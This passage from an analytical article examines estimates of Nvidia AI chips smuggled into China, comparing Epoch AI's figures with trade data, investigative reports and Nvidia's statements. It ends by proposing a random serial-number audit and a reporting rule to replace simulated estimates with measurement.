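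If none of these chips were already in Epoch AI's list, the known total would rise from 157,000 to almost 400,000, or 85 per cent of the 466,000 chips in its central estimate. That would mean either that reporters and investigators have found far more than a quarter of the smuggled chips, or that the true total is well above that estimate. But the overlap with Megaspeed's purchases is unclear, and some of the chips may have moved in 2026. The figures also imply a price of $31,250 per chip, exactly the same as Epoch AI's entry for Super Micro, so someone may have calculated the number of chips from their total value.

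Trade statistics provide a check that does not depend on the same brokers and indictments. Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smugglers have less reason to hide shipments from Chinese officials than from Malaysian ones because, according to Epoch AI, selling these chips is legal in China.

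The $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 100,000 chips at $31,250 each. But it could also have an innocent cause, because customs offices usually record imports by the country where the goods were made, and exports by the destination the exporter gives. A server made in Malaysia and sold through a Singaporean trader might therefore appear in China's figures for imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China. Some smugglers told reporters they labelled chips as tea or toys, and those chips would be missing from both countries' figures.

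C4ADS (2026) mapped several routes that were still active in September, including purchases by Chinese universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Liu's *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* reports that in October the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 B300s through monitoring systems linked to the network of state-owned China Telecom. Thirty-two chips would fill four servers. The finding is good evidence that B300s have reached China, but it can't support an estimate of how many.

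The highest recent figure comes from analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. They claim to have tracked more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips to China, or up to 1.5 million chips. That is above the top of Epoch AI's interval for chips, although it covers most of an additional year. The conversion from gigawatts to chips also assumes only 1 kilowatt per chip. An eight-chip H100 server uses 10.2 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s. A rack of 72 Blackwells uses 120 kilowatts, so the same power would run about 900,000 Blackwells.

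### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia has disputed the importance of smuggling more than any particular estimate. When the *Financial Times* asked about the $1 billion in sales, the company called building data centres from smuggled products "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because it services only authorised products. This is a fair point about how useful the chips are, and ChinaTalk also doubts that buyers can run all of them in large clusters without Nvidia's help. But the objection does not reduce the number of chips that were smuggled.

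Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" in October 2026, after the discovery on China Telecom's network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Epoch AI's median estimate is small compared with the world's AI chips, but it is roughly a third of the computing power in China, the comparison that matters for the export controls.

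Grunewald reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the company had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang said at the Senate hearing on December 3 that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. He also said Megaspeed had blocked some inspections. It is hard to see how Nvidia could count every chip if Megaspeed blocked some inspections. Until Nvidia publishes the count, Epoch AI's range of zero to 50,000 for Megaspeed seems reasonable.

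### Replacing the estimate with a measurement

BIS could learn more from a random sample than from another simulation. Suppose exporters have shipped 2 million chips to a region, and an auditor looks for 1,000 of them, chosen at random by serial number, and cannot find 100. The best estimate is that 10 per cent of the shipped chips, or 200,000, cannot be found, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 160,000 to 240,000. Some of those would be in storage or poorly recorded, so the result would be an upper bound on diversion from those shipments, provided the auditor could trust each identification. The range would still be far narrower than Epoch AI's, whose upper end is more than five times its lower end.

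The sample would need a complete list of serial numbers, and Grunewald and Fist propose a rule that would help create one. Under their draft, an owner would have to tell BIS whenever more than 100 controlled chips changed location or owner abroad within three months, and give each chip's serial number, new owner and new address. The rule would cover a vendor who sold 1,000 chips a month but not one who sold 17. Smugglers would presumably file nothing or lie, but reports from honest owners would account for many lawfully resold chips that would otherwise be untracked.
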